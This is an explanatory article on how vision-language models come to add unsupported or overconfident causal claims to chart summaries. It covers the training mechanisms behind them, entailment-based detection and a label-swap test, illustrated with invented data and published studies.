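# Unsupported causal and overconfident claims in vision-language model summaries of charts: how they arise and how to detect them

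## What a chart can support and what a summary may add to it

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and writes text. One common use is writing chart summaries, which convey what a chart shows. A summary can be a caption, a longer description, or the alt text that screen readers read aloud to blind users. The survey *Natural Language Generation for Visualizations* (Hoque and Islam, 2024) defines the task as explaining how to interpret a chart, or what its important patterns, trends and outliers are. Some systems receive the table of data used to draw the chart, while others receive only the image.

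A summary can make claims that the chart doesn't support. Given a line chart of a falling death rate, a model may describe the fall correctly and then attribute it to vaccination, even though the chart shows nothing about vaccination. That is a causal claim, a statement that one thing produced, prevented or changed another. It may well be true, which makes it harder to catch than a misread number, because a reader who checks it against general knowledge will find it plausible. It may also be overconfident, meaning that it is worded with more certainty than the evidence allows.

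### How a model turns a chart into text

According to *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026), recent vision-language models have converged on a design that joins two separately pretrained networks, an image encoder and a large language model.

Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, an introductory book, sets out the steps. The encoder cuts the image into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and converts each square into a vector, a list of numbers. It then adjusts each vector in the light of all the others, so that the results (called visual tokens) carry local detail as well as the layout of the whole. On a chart, one square might hold a piece of the line and another a digit from the axis. The language model takes in the visual tokens together with the user's request and writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a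 word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If v stands for the visual tokens and q for the request, the probability of a summary made of tokens t₁ to tₙ is

p(t₁, …, tₙ | v, q) = p(t₁ | v, q) × p(t₂ | t₁, v, q) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, v, q).

The model produces every word of the summary through this one calculation, whether the word is based on the chart or is merely common in writing about death rates. The finished text doesn't show which words are which.

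Training sets the probabilities. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) describes the usual first stage. Developers pair an image with its caption, add a simple request such as "Describe this image", and train the model to answer with the caption. This stage changes only a small connecting network, which converts the encoder's vectors into a form the language model can use. A second stage uses more complex requests about images.

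The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Qwen Team, shows the scale of training. The team trained the connecting network on about 67 billion tokens of image-caption pairs, visual knowledge collections and text-recognition data, then trained the whole model on roughly two trillion more, including plain text and web documents that mix words with pictures. The later stages used about 1.2 million example requests and answers, imitation of stronger models, and reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more probable. These stages were meant partly to align the model with human preferences. When selecting the examples, the team used reward models, which grade answers, to score candidates on correctness, completeness, clarity and helpfulness, with special emphasis on accurate use of the visual information in image tasks.

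### Four levels of description

A vision-language model can make a few kinds of statements about a chart. The most widely used classification comes from *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions* (2021), for which Lundgard and Satyanarayan asked 120 people to describe 50 charts and sorted the resulting 2,147 sentences into four levels.

- Level 1, construction, covers how the chart is built: its type, title, axes, labels and colours.
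- Level 2, statistics, covers what one can compute from the underlying data, such as extremes, averages and comparisons between points.
- Level 3, trends, covers the patterns and exceptions that a viewer perceives in the drawn chart.
- Level 4, outside context, covers explanations, current events and specialist knowledge that the viewer brings to the chart.

For causal claims, the most important boundary is between Levels 3 and 4. Eliza and Rahman (2026), in *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?*, illustrate it with share prices. Observing a sharp decline in 2008 is Level 3, and linking that decline to the global financial crisis is Level 4.

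People readily go beyond what a chart shows. About 13% of the sentences in Lundgard and Satyanarayan's collection were Level 4, written by participants whom the researchers had asked to go beyond titles and axes. One participant, describing a bar chart of COVID-19 mortality by age, linked the higher rates among older people to a "decrease in their immunity", though the chart held only age groups and percentages. Another saw Google's share price drop and inferred that the company had been through "some kind of a crisis in 2009". In 2021, Lundgard and Satyanarayan still thought that only people could produce Level 4 sentences, apart from a few narrow systems. By 2026, Eliza and Rahman were collecting them from three general-purpose models. Blind and sighted readers differ sharply on whether they want such sentences.

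### Supported, contradicted and unsupported claims

In an invented example, a line chart shows weekly deaths per 100,000 people from an infectious disease. The values are 12.0, 9.0, 6.0, 4.2 and 3.0 at weeks 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. The chart has one line, no notes and no calendar dates. A vision-language model writes a summary with five claims, listed as (a) to (e) in the table below.

Each claim in a summary is supported, contradicted, or unsupported. A claim is supported if a reader can find it in the chart or its underlying data, or calculate it from them. It is contradicted if the chart or its data show it to be false. It is unsupported if the chart and its data neither support nor contradict it, even if it is true.

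| Claim in the invented summary | Level | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The rate fell from 12.0 to 3.0. | 2 | Supported | Both values are on the chart. |
| (b) That is a drop of 75%. | 2 | Supported | (12.0 − 3.0) ÷ 12.0 = 0.75 |
| (c) It fell faster in the first ten weeks. | 3 | Supported | The rate lost 6.0 in weeks 0 to 10 and 3.0 in weeks 10 to 20. |
| (d) Vaccination caused the fall. | 4 | Unsupported | The chart holds nothing about vaccination or any other cause. |
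| (e) Immunity will keep the rate low. | 4 | Unsupported | The chart holds no measure of immunity and ends at week 20. |

The chart contradicts none of the five. It would contradict "The rate halved over the twenty weeks", since the rate fell by three quarters. Someone who checked only the numbers in this summary would find no error.

Whether the data support claim (c), about speed, depends on how speed is measured. The rate fell from 12.0 to 6.0 deaths per 100,000 in the first half of the period and from 6.0 to 3.0 in the second, so the fall was twice as fast in the first half in absolute terms but equally fast in percentage terms. The absolute reading is the ordinary one, since it matches the slope a viewer sees, and it supports the claim. But a checker has to settle what the claim means before deciding whether the data support it.

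The forecast, (e), claims without support that immunity is holding the rate down and that it will continue to do so. Lundgard and Satyanarayan place a forecast at Level 3 if it simply extends a visible trend, and at Level 4 if it draws on specialist knowledge. "The rate will probably keep falling" would be a Level 3 forecast, but it would still concern weeks for which the chart has no data.

Levels and categories are easy to confuse. A sentence's level describes the kind of thing it is about, and its category describes how it relates to the evidence. For example, "The rate fell by 60%" is a Level 2 statement in the "contradicted" category. Eliza and Rahman used labels closer to the categories. They had each model label its own claims DIRECT if the input supported them explicitly, DERIVED if they needed a calculation or inference, and SPECULATIVE if they came from outside knowledge. In the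 invented summary, "12.0 to 3.0" would be DIRECT and the claim about vaccination would be SPECULATIVE. The 75% could be DIRECT or DERIVED, because Eliza and Rahman's prompt also counted anything "directly calculable" as DIRECT. As they stress, a SPECULATIVE claim is not necessarily false.

### Entailment

The three categories have a longer history in the study of language, under the name of entailment. A source entails a sentence if the sentence must be true whenever the source is. *Visual Entailment* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea from texts to photographs. It labels each pair of an image and a sentence as entailment if the image has enough evidence to conclude that the sentence is true, contradiction if it has enough to conclude that the sentence is false, and neutral otherwise. These labels match supported, contradicted and unsupported, respectively.

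*VEglue* (2024) illustrates the neutral label with a picture of a girl and a boy and a sentence saying that they "are waiting for their father". The picture shows the children but not that they are waiting for their father, although they could be. Similarly, in the claim "Vaccination caused the fall", the chart shows the fall but not its cause.

The invented chart entails neither that vaccination caused the fall nor that it had no effect, so a summary that denied vaccination any role would also be unsupported.

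The strict definition requires that a statement "must be true", while the working one requires only "enough evidence to conclude" that it is, which leaves room for judgement. *e-SNLI-VE* (2020) reproduces instructions for its human raters that use the looser wording, with neutral as the label for cases where the evidence in the image "is insufficient to draw a conclusion". A rater who already believes that vaccines cut deaths could look at a falling line and feel that the evidence suffices, but that judgement would depend on a belief that is not in the image.

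### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness is the degree to which a summary says only what its source supports. Factuality is the degree to which it is true of the world. A summary can have one without the other. If a clerk mistyped the last value in the invented table and the true rate at week 20 was 5.0, "The rate fell to 3.0" would be faithful but false. A summary that added a correct explanation from general knowledge would be unfaithful, even though the explanation was factual.

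Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, measured the gap for news. For each of 500 BBC articles, they took five one-sentence summaries, four from computer systems and one by the journalist. Three annotators marked every stretch of text that the article did not support. The researchers separated intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the article, from extrinsic ones, which add material that nobody could infer from it. An extrinsic hallucination is close to an unsupported claim. In 73.1% of the best system's summaries, all three annotators agreed on at least one hallucinated word. The figure for the journalists' summaries was 76.9%, and nearly all of their hallucinations were extrinsic. The journalists were writing introductions and included true details that the article left out, and the researchers simply presumed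 their sentences to be factual. When annotators looked up the best system's hallucinations, they found that over 90% were wrong. Those systems had far less knowledge of the world than current models, so there is no reason to expect that last figure to hold today. As models get better at adding true details, checking whether a summary is true will reveal less about whether it stayed with the source.

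The same study compared several automatic scores with the human judgements. Scores from a model trained to recognise entailment had a rank correlation of 0.43 with human ratings of faithfulness and 0.26 with ratings of factuality. ROUGE, a standard measure that counts words shared with a reference summary, reached at most 0.20 for faithfulness. The entailment score was the best of these measures, though only a moderate one, and it tracked faithfulness better than factuality, as the definition of entailment would suggest.

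Maynez and colleagues report no consensus on whether unfaithful additions are a fault, and they accept additions that are factual and improve the summary. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also allows that correct additions could improve a summary. This is reasonable for news. If a summary supplies the year of an election that the article left out, anyone can look it up. The case for tolerating additions is weakest for causal claims about data, because no reference work lists the cause of a particular fall in a particular death rate, and establishing it takes a study.

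The numbers in the invented example describe no real disease, so nothing makes "vaccination caused the fall" true or false. A reader can still see from the chart alone that the claim is unsupported.

### Why one falling line does not identify a cause

If we ignore the lag between infection and death, a death rate is the infection rate multiplied by the share of infected people who die. At week 0 of the invented chart, 1,200 infections per 100,000 people with 1% of the infected dying would give the death rate of 12.0. The 3.0 at week 20 could come from 300 infections with 1% dying, 1,200 with 0.25% dying, or 600 with 0.5% dying. The chart shows only the death rate, so all three possibilities would produce the same line.

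Several causes could lower the number of infections or the share of infected people who die. Many infections spread less as the season changes. Infections also fall when people meet less often, whether by choice or because the authorities restrict gatherings. Better treatment lowers the share who die. People who have recovered have some immunity from having been infected, so the word "immunity" in the invented forecast is ambiguous about its source. Reporting delay can lower the line without any change in the disease. If death certificates take weeks to reach the statistics office, the latest points are too low and will rise when the office revises them. Delay alone would hardly account for a drop that began at week 0, but it could exaggerate the end of one. Vaccination can lower both infections and the share who die, so it fits the line as well. A fall would be expected under each of these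 explanations, so seeing one gives no grounds for choosing among them.

What the chart lacks is a view of what would have happened otherwise. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, call this the counterfactual, the course the trend would have taken without the intervention. Their method estimates it from the period before the intervention began, with the equation

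Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX.

Y is the outcome and T is the time elapsed. X is 0 before the intervention and 1 after it. β₁ is the trend before the intervention, and β₂ and β₃ measure the jump and the change in slope once it starts. The invented chart gives Y and T but not the date vaccination began, so X cannot be defined, and β₂ and β₃, which would represent an effect, cannot be estimated.

Knowing when a programme began is not enough to show that it had an effect if the earlier trend is missing. In *How Do You Know Which Health Care Effectiveness Research You Can Trust?*, Soumerai, Starr and Majumdar (2015) describe the 100,000 Lives Campaign, a programme to prevent deaths in American hospitals. Its organisers announced that it had saved 122,300 lives in 18 months, based on death rates from the year before it began and the years it ran. Soumerai and colleagues obtained the longer record,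 which showed that hospital deaths had already fallen from 2.72 per 100 discharges in 1993 to 2.13 in 2004, before the campaign opened in January 2005, and that they kept falling at roughly the same pace. The researchers conclude that the programme probably had no effect on the trend.

The invented chart has a real counterpart in *Association of COVID-19 mortality with COVID-19 vaccination rates in Rhineland-Palatinate*, which also covers 20 weeks, the first 20 of 2021, in one German state. Vaccination began and deaths fell. But infections fell in every age group towards week 6, when hardly anyone under 80 had been vaccinated, and deaths among people aged 60 to 79 were dropping before it was their turn to be vaccinated. These parallel trends made it hard to assess the vaccination campaign directly from mortality rates. In Israel the complication was a lockdown. *Reduction in COVID-19 Patients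 Requiring Mechanical Ventilation* records a strict stay-at-home order that took effect on 8 January 2021, less than three weeks after vaccination started.

Data from many weeks before a known starting date would show whether the fall was already under way, but would not rule out the effects of other events in the same period, such as a new treatment or a change in how officials record deaths. To account for these, Lopez Bernal and colleagues suggest a control group, a population that went through the same season and events but that the intervention did not reach. Introducing the intervention in different places at different times serves a similar purpose. Soumerai and colleagues rank randomised trials and time series with a control group as strong designs, a single time series with a known interruption as intermediate, and a bare before-and-after comparison as weak. The invented chart ranks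 below all of these because it has no before and after.

*Decreases in COVID-19 Cases, Emergency Department Visits, Hospital Admissions, and Deaths* compared age groups in the United States. It found declines among adults of all ages in early 2021 and significantly larger ones among older adults, more of whom had been vaccinated. It concluded that there was a "likely contribution" from vaccination, a much weaker claim than "vaccination caused the fall".

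The groups also have to be alike in other respects. Soumerai and colleagues describe studies in which older people who had chosen a flu vaccine died less often than those who had not. A later study found the same apparent protection before, during and after the flu season. A flu vaccine cannot prevent flu deaths when no flu is circulating, so the more likely explanation is that the people who chose the vaccine were already healthier.

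## Training captions that say more than their charts show

A journalist who captions a chart of falling deaths may have good grounds for naming a cause, such as a comparison between age groups described later in the article. Readers can look at that comparison, but a model trained only on the chart and its caption isn't given it. Lim, Ahn and Kim (2025), in *CHARTCAP*, identify this as a general fault in collections of real charts. Caption writers work with the surrounding text in mind, and collectors pair the captions with the images without checking them. Training then requires a model to predict information that the image doesn't contain.

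### How a mismatched caption trains a model

Suppose the invented chart appeared in a news article with this caption: "The weekly death rate fell from 12.0 to 3.0 per 100,000 in twenty weeks, driven by the vaccination campaign." The article gave the campaign's starting date and compared the region with another that started later. A program that gathers training data saves the image and the caption but not the article.

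In training, the model gives each token of the saved caption a probability, p. Training reduces the loss, which is the sum of −ln p over those tokens, so a token with a low probability adds a lot to it. The model can reduce the loss on "12.0" and "3.0" by reading the chart more accurately. Better reading doesn't help with "driven by the vaccination campaign", because the same line on the chart would fit a caption that credited a new treatment. Those words still count towards the loss, and the model can reduce their part of it only by giving a high probability to whatever usually follows a falling death rate in other captions.

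Some invented numbers show how strong the pressure is. A training set has 100 charts like this one, and nothing in the images reveals the cause. Sixty captions credit vaccination, 25 credit a new treatment, and 15 stop after describing the trend. If we treat the ending as a single choice among these three, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the shares in the training set:

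−(0.60 ln 0.60 + 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.15 ln 0.15) ≈ 0.94.

A model that described only what the chart shows might stop after the trend with probability 0.98 and give each explanation a probability of 0.01. Its average loss would be about 3.92, so training would push it towards naming a cause. After training, the model would name a cause for 85% of similar charts if it sampled endings according to their probabilities. If it always picked the most likely ending, it would name vaccination as the cause every time, including for the 25 charts whose writers credited a treatment.

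Even if all 85 of the writers' explanations were true, the model would still learn to give a cause for a line that doesn't show one.

### Captions written with and without an article

How much outside context a set of captions contains depends on how researchers gathered them. For *Chart-to-Text*, Kantharaj, Leong and colleagues (2022) collected 44,096 charts from two websites. For the 34,811 from Statista, a data platform, they kept only the text between the chart and the next heading, because later text often gave background such as a company's history. The other 9,285 came from articles by the Pew Research Center, which publishes on public opinion and social trends. Those articles often had several charts and didn't indicate which paragraphs belonged to which chart, so the researchers took up to 11 nearby paragraphs for each chart and used a program and crowdworkers to select the relevant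 ones. Paragraphs that the workers judged only partly relevant also counted, so one that gave a chart's figures and then explained them could enter the collection whole.

In a sample of 100 summaries from each website, 10.94% of the Statista sentences and 12.93% of the Pew sentences were contextual or domain-specific, the equivalent of Level 4. Given the average summary length, that is about one such sentence for every two Pew summaries and every three or four Statista summaries. Some of these sentences presumably give background rather than causes. The percentages may also leave out some causal claims, because Kantharaj and colleagues mention causal relations, along with trends, under a separate category that made up 30.49% of the Pew sentences.

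A model built to catch errors was also trained on these sentences. In *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a checker to decide whether a chart entails a sentence, using sentences from Chart-to-Text paired with their charts as examples of entailment. If roughly one in nine of those sentences was contextual, the checker learned from some of its examples to accept statements that the chart doesn't support.

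*VisText* (Tang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, 2023) avoided the problem by collecting new captions from crowdworkers, who saw each chart with a description of its construction but no article. The researchers redrew the charts from the Statista tables in Chart-to-Text. They asked the workers to describe trends and patterns without using background knowledge, and left Level 4 content for future work. When they classified the 454 statements in 230 of the captions, they put none at Level 4, though 10 fitted no level. Their procedure extended that of Lundgard and Satyanarayan, whose participants wrote about 13% of their sentences at Level 4. Since the tables came from the same collection as the Statista summaries, the difference between those summaries and the new captions is probably due to the instructions and the missing article, not the data.

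### Removing unsupported sentences from the training text

Obaid ul Islam, Škrjanec and colleagues (2023) tested whether such captions cause a model to add unsupported information in *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization*. Their models received each chart's data table as text instead of its image, so they had no picture to misread. Summaries from existing systems still contradicted the tables and added information that was not in them. For a chart of road rage among American drivers, one system added that the survey ran online and that every participant held a valid driving licence, neither of which the chart showed.

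The researchers first made the input easier to use by including the title and axis labels and placing each value next to its category. They then retrained T5, a language model, on Statista summaries. None of the 50 outputs they checked contradicted the table, but 18 still had extrinsic hallucinations.

They then found that 20 of 50 human-written summaries in the training text contained information that the chart didn't support. To test whether this mattered, they took AutoChart, a dataset whose summaries contained no such information, and made a second version by inserting irrelevant sentences at random places. GPT-2, an early language model, wrote these sentences. A T5 model trained on the original summaries produced no hallucinations in 50 outputs, while one trained on the altered summaries produced 27 extrinsic hallucinations in 50 outputs. Because only the training text had changed, this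 is good evidence that unsupported additions to the training text cause unsupported additions in the output. However, the inserted sentences were irrelevant machine-written text, not plausible explanations of trends. The altered text also made 43 of the 50 outputs repetitive, which suggests that it damaged the model in more than one way.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues cleaned the Statista summaries by splitting each one into sentences and giving each sentence, with the data table, to a model trained to recognise entailment. They deleted any sentence that scored 0.3 or below, a threshold they had chosen by experiment. The filter handled only 69 of 100 summaries correctly, but when they retrained T5 on the filtered text, 4 of 50 outputs contained hallucinations, compared with 18 before.

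Human raters also noticed the improvement. The researchers recruited 25 native English speakers, and five of them rated each of 50 summaries per model. For the model trained on unfiltered text, the raters reported outside information in 38% of cases and judged the values correct in 56%. For the model trained on filtered text, the figures were 17% and 76%. The researchers' own count of outside information for the filtered model was 4 in 50, or 8%, about half the raters' figure, so either the raters were stricter or they saw a worse set of summaries.

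A drawback of the filter was that it could delete sentences but not rewrite them. After the model was trained on the filtered text, 28% of its summaries were only one sentence long. The invented caption has two correct values and an unsupported cause in a single sentence, so the filter must either keep the cause or delete the values with it.

The study counted all outside information together, including survey details, company background and causes, so its figures don't show how much causal claims alone declined.

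### Captions limited to what is visible

Lim and colleagues replaced the captions altogether. Their dataset, ChartCap, pairs 565,000 real charts with new captions that commercial models wrote from the images alone. They started with 3.1 million images from earlier collections and removed any that weren't a single chart of one of nine common types, such as line, bar and pie charts.

The new captions follow a schema, a list of what a caption must cover for each type of chart. For a line chart, the list includes the title, axes, legend, labels, selected values, highest and lowest points, range, comparisons and trend, but not a cause. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted these items under prompts that allowed approximate readings but otherwise told them not to guess or include anything not visible. They wrote "not specified" for anything missing, and a smaller model turned the results into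 sentences. In a manual check of 100 charts, the extraction step was 94% accurate. For the invented chart, such a caption would give the starting value of 12.0, the final value of 3.0, the range of 9.0 and the downward trend, without giving a cause.

The researchers also introduced an automatic measure, the Visual Consistency Score, based on the idea that a good caption should contain enough information to redraw the chart. A language model turns the caption into plotting code, and the code produces a new chart. An image encoder then converts the original chart, I, and the redrawn one, Î, into vectors and measures their similarity. The score is the average over N charts:

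Visual Consistency Score = (1/N) Σ Sim(Iᵢ, Îᵢ).

This score measures misreadings and omissions much better than invented causes. If a caption gave 2.0 as the final value of the invented chart, the redrawn line would end too low. If it added that vaccination caused the fall, the redrawn line would normally be the same, because a line chart has no mark for a cause. The addition could lower the score only if the code printed it on the chart. Lim and colleagues tested the score's sensitivity by correcting errors in 100 captions by hand. None of the three types of error they corrected involved a cause. Correcting misidentified high and low points raised the score by 1.3%, correcting invented axis details raised it by 6.1%, and adding missing data series raised it by 4.7%.

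The human comparisons come closer, because raters had to choose the caption with fewer hallucinations, defined as information that can't be inferred from the chart. That definition covers invented causes but doesn't separate them from other unsupported additions. In the first comparison, Lim and colleagues compared ChartCap with ChartSumm, which they considered the best of the earlier datasets. Raters saw a chart and its caption from each dataset, and preferred ChartCap in about 91% of judgements on accuracy and 67% on hallucinations.

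The raters also agreed much less about hallucinations than about accuracy. Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, was 0.23 for hallucinations and 0.80 for accuracy.

The researchers then trained Phi-3.5-Vision, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on ChartCap. Raters chose the trained model's captions as having fewer hallucinations in 56 to 57% of comparisons with the untrained version and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in 58% of comparisons with the human-written captions in VisText. Removing causes can explain little of the VisText result, since the people who wrote those captions were told to leave out background knowledge.

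Training the same model on 250,000 of the original captions lowered its Visual Consistency Score from 0.832 to 0.766, whereas training on ChartCap raised it to 0.883. The original captions' short length is at least as likely to explain the drop as their outside context. Captions in two of the source collections averaged about 45 words, compared with 231 in ChartCap. A model that learns to write short captions leaves out details needed to redraw a chart, so its score would fall even if it added nothing from outside the chart.

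### People make the same causal errors

The writers of captions in articles often had evidence for the causes they named, but many people who write about charts have none. *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks* (Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues, 2023) classified 9,958 Twitter posts with charts about COVID-19, published between May 2020 and September 2021. In 1,539 of them, the writer used the chart to argue for an opinion. The most common reasoning error, inferring a cause from the chart, appeared in 691 of these posts (45%). Writers misread the chart in only 10 posts.

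This error appeared in 42.2% of posts that supported public health measures such as masks and vaccination, 43.5% of posts that opposed them, and 85.3% of the 68 posts that promoted alternative treatments. One author classified the full set of posts, so the exact numbers depend on that author's judgement, but the gap between causal errors and misreadings is too large for that to explain.

Two of the posts closely resemble the invented example. One writer credited vaccination with a fall in UK hospitalisations. Another credited ivermectin, a drug that clinical trials have not shown to work against COVID-19, with a fall in cases in Mexico in early 2021. Only evidence from outside the charts makes the first explanation much more plausible than the second.

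*Data Visualization Influencers* (2026) found the same habit among people who made political charts on X (formerly Twitter). They "overwhelmingly used causal inference", blaming the Biden presidency for peaks in immigration and national debt and crediting Trump with the dips. When they compared immigration under the two presidents, they largely ignored how COVID-19 quarantine policies affected who could enter the country.

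*How Data Narratives Go Wrong* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds a taxonomy of errors from 700 pieces of writing about data. Inaccurate numbers (20.2%), mismatches between charts and text (16.6%) and selective reasoning (14.5%) were the most common overall, so the percentages don't support the paper's description of causal errors as the most prevalent kind. Causal errors appeared in 23.8% of the 200 examples drawn from earlier research on charts, compared with 13.8% of 300 fact-checked claims, which were mostly text. Mismatches between chart and text reached 41.9% in the chart group, often because the text added a causal explanation or generalisation to a chart that only described a pattern.

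These percentages don't show how often ordinary writers make errors, because Fu and colleagues looked for examples where errors were likely. They also aren't independent of the Twitter study. Half of the chart group came from an existing collection of COVID-19 posts that appears to be the one Lisnic and colleagues assembled.

General-purpose models train on web documents, which probably include causal claims that go beyond what the accompanying charts show. The training loss treats a causal sentence the same way whether it rests on a trial or a guess, so it does not teach the model to distinguish the two.

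### Whether the account extends to large models

The evidence that captions cause unsupported additions comes from retraining small models. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues retrained T5, and Lim and colleagues retrained vision-language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In both studies, the models trained on the captions being studied last, which gave those captions an unusually strong influence on how the models wrote.

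Chart captions are a small part of a large general-purpose model's training data, which also includes articles, textbooks and conversations. Removing explanations from every caption would leave those in the articles, and the model could still supply a cause from its knowledge of the world. None of these experiments retrained a large model after removing explanations from its captions, so the share of its causal claims that comes from captions is unknown.

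Specialised chart models and general-purpose models seem to make different kinds of errors. Huang and colleagues compared specialised models, fine-tuned on captions from VisText and Pew, with GPT-4V and Bard, two large general-purpose models from 2023. The specialised models' captions had more obvious faults, such as statements about things absent from the chart. These models also made fewer errors on VisText charts than on Pew charts, while the general-purpose models did the reverse. This is consistent with specialised models learning unsupported claims from their training captions, since the Pew captions came from articles and the VisText captions did not. But Pew charts are also more complex and more often have printed values, which Huang and colleagues suggest general-purpose models are better at using.

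Large models also add details without being retrained on captions. While building ChartCap, Lim and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 93% accurate on broad tasks such as identifying a chart's type, title and trend, under prompts that told it not to guess. Most of its errors involved types and titles, where it tended to invent information based on a guess about the chart's overall theme. An invented title is less serious than an invented cause, but the captions in these retraining experiments can't explain it.

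## Causes supplied from the model's knowledge of the world

A model that can guess a missing title from a chart's general theme can also guess a cause from the title. The news reports and encyclopedias in its training data explain why COVID-19 deaths fell in 2021 or why company profits dropped in 2020, so it can do this without training on captions that name causes. When a chart's title, dates or place name match an event described in those sources, the model can present the cause given there as the reason for the trend in the chart.

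### How a label selects a cause

A chart's title and axis labels are text inside the image, so they reach the language model as visual tokens together with the line. To see how much each contributes, let A and B be two causes that writers commonly give for a change like the one shown. For an ideal model that predicted writers' explanations perfectly, Bayes' rule gives

p(A | line, labels) / p(B | line, labels) = [p(line | A, labels) / p(line | B, labels)] × [p(A | labels) / p(B | labels)].

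The first ratio on the right compares how often a line like this occurs with each explanation. The second compares how often writers give each explanation for charts with those labels, whatever the line looks like. Death rates tend to fall with both vaccination and restrictions on gatherings, so the first ratio is close to 1 and the choice between them depends mostly on the labels.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of every 100 explanations in writing about COVID-19 deaths in early 2021 credit vaccination and 20 credit restrictions. The odds then favor vaccination over restrictions by 3.5 to 1. If the same chart is dated spring 2020, and 1 of every 100 explanations in writing about that period credits vaccination while 60 credit restrictions, the odds favor restrictions by 60 to 1. Training pushes a real network toward this calculation, though the network only approximates it.

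These probabilities describe what people write, which can differ from what happened. Reporting delay might explain part of the fall at the end of a chart, but few articles are about reporting delay, so a model is unlikely to mention it.

The human-written text with a chart in GZERO Media's *The Graphic Truth* gives the familiar explanation, crediting the American vaccine rollout with spreading immunity through parts of the country and adding that the death rate is "also plummeting". That chart showed vaccine doses alongside deaths, but the two curves alone would not establish that vaccination caused the decline. Our World in Data's *How do death rates from COVID-19 differ between people who are vaccinated* (2021) argues for comparing the death rates of vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and warns that the spread of the disease, waning immunity, new strains and boosters can change the comparison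 over time. The invented chart does not allow this comparison because it has a single line for the whole population.

The example of a model crediting vaccination or immunity for a falling death rate on a chart is hypothetical, as no published study appears to report a real case. The closest published case is about profits.

### A pandemic blamed for a fall in profits

Hoque and Islam gave ChatGPT (version 3.5), as text, the data table behind a line chart of net income at Adidas and Puma from 2006 to 2020. The model's summary described a "slight dip" in Adidas's income, from 1,947 million euros in 2019 to 674 million in 2020, and attributed it to the COVID-19 pandemic. The table contained only company names, years and amounts, so the model apparently inferred the cause from the year. Hoque and Islam saw the model attribute changes around the peak of the pandemic to COVID-19 in several line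 charts from Statista, but they describe the study as exploratory and give no count.

They doubt the explanation because, they write, Puma's income rose over a similar period. That is hard to accept, since the summary they reprint lists "a low of 68.5 million euros in 2020" for Puma. But the comparison couldn't show whether the explanation is right, whichever way Puma's income moved. A pandemic could hurt one company and help its rival, for example if one depended more on its own shops. If both companies' incomes had fallen, something other than the pandemic might have affected them both. The table doesn't support the claim about COVID-19 in either case.

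The sentence also calls a fall from 1,947 to 674 a "slight dip", when it is a drop of 65%. A checker comparing the summary with the data could catch this error, but it would not flag the cause, which is quite plausible.

The model had the exact numbers, so misreading an image can't explain the added cause. *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?* similarly reports that models still made some speculative claims when given a chart's data.

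In another example, from *From Charts to Fair Narratives*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4o-mini a chart of the number of charities in the United Kingdom, which grew from about 600,000 in 1998 to over a million in 2015, and asked for a summary and an opinion. The model wrote that the growth reflected a rising commitment to social good and community support. A change in the rules for registering charities could produce the same increase. The model had no famous event to draw on and used a general, flattering idea of why a country might have more charities.

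### The label-swap test

The label-swap test shows whether the line or the label led the model to a cause, which a single summary can't show. The tester keeps the chart's data fixed and changes its title, dates or named group. The test has six steps.

1. Draw the chart from a known table, so that every version has exactly the same values, scale and colours.
2. Make a version for each label, changing one thing at a time where possible.
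3. Remove other clues to the original subject, such as a source line, a logo or a telling file name.
4. Give each version to the model in a fresh conversation with the same request, and collect several summaries, because sampling makes a model's answers vary.
5. Record the cause that each summary names, or that it names none.
6. Compare the versions with each other, and also compare two batches of summaries from the same version, to see how much the causes vary by chance.

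The invented chart names no disease and has no calendar dates, so the test can add them. All versions keep the values 12.0, 9.0, 6.0, 4.2 and 3.0. One has the title "COVID-19 deaths per 100,000, January to May 2021". Another covers March to July 2020, before the general vaccination campaigns began. The last is retitled "Complaints per 100,000 customers". The results below, for batches of 20 summaries, are also invented.

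| Label on the invented chart | Vaccination | Restrictions | Better service | No cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths, 2021 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| COVID-19 deaths, 2021 (repeat) | 12 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| COVID-19 deaths, 2020 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| Customer complaints | 0 | 0 | 13 | 7 |

One way to measure the change is to take the share of summaries in each column, p(c) for one batch and r(c) for another, and calculate

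D = ½ Σ |p(c) − r(c)|.

D is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the batches have no answer in common. It is 0.05 between the two batches for 2021, which is a rough guide to chance variation. It rises to 0.65 when the date is moved from 2021 to 2020, and to 0.75 when the subject is changed to complaints.

The share of summaries that name any cause changes much less. It is 75% for 2021, 60% for 2020 and 65% for complaints. In these invented results, the label mostly determines which cause the model names. The model's tendency to name one at all could come from training captions or from the wording of the request.

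Since only the label differs between versions, a change well beyond chance variation in the causes the model gives must be due to the label, so the line alone didn't determine the cause. The test doesn't show that the cause is false, or even that the model was wrong to use the label. An epidemiologist would also consider different causes for a fall in 2020 and one in 2021, but would then look for evidence to decide between them, and the chart has none.

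Nor does a change reveal where the model learned the story. Captions, articles or both could have taught it to connect "2021" with vaccination.

An unchanged cause is harder to interpret. If a model credited "better management" in every version, the test would show no change, yet the chart wouldn't support the claim. If it credited vaccination for the decline in 2020, it would have failed to account for the date, and anyone who knew when vaccination began could say that the claim was false as well as unsupported.

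### Changing the country

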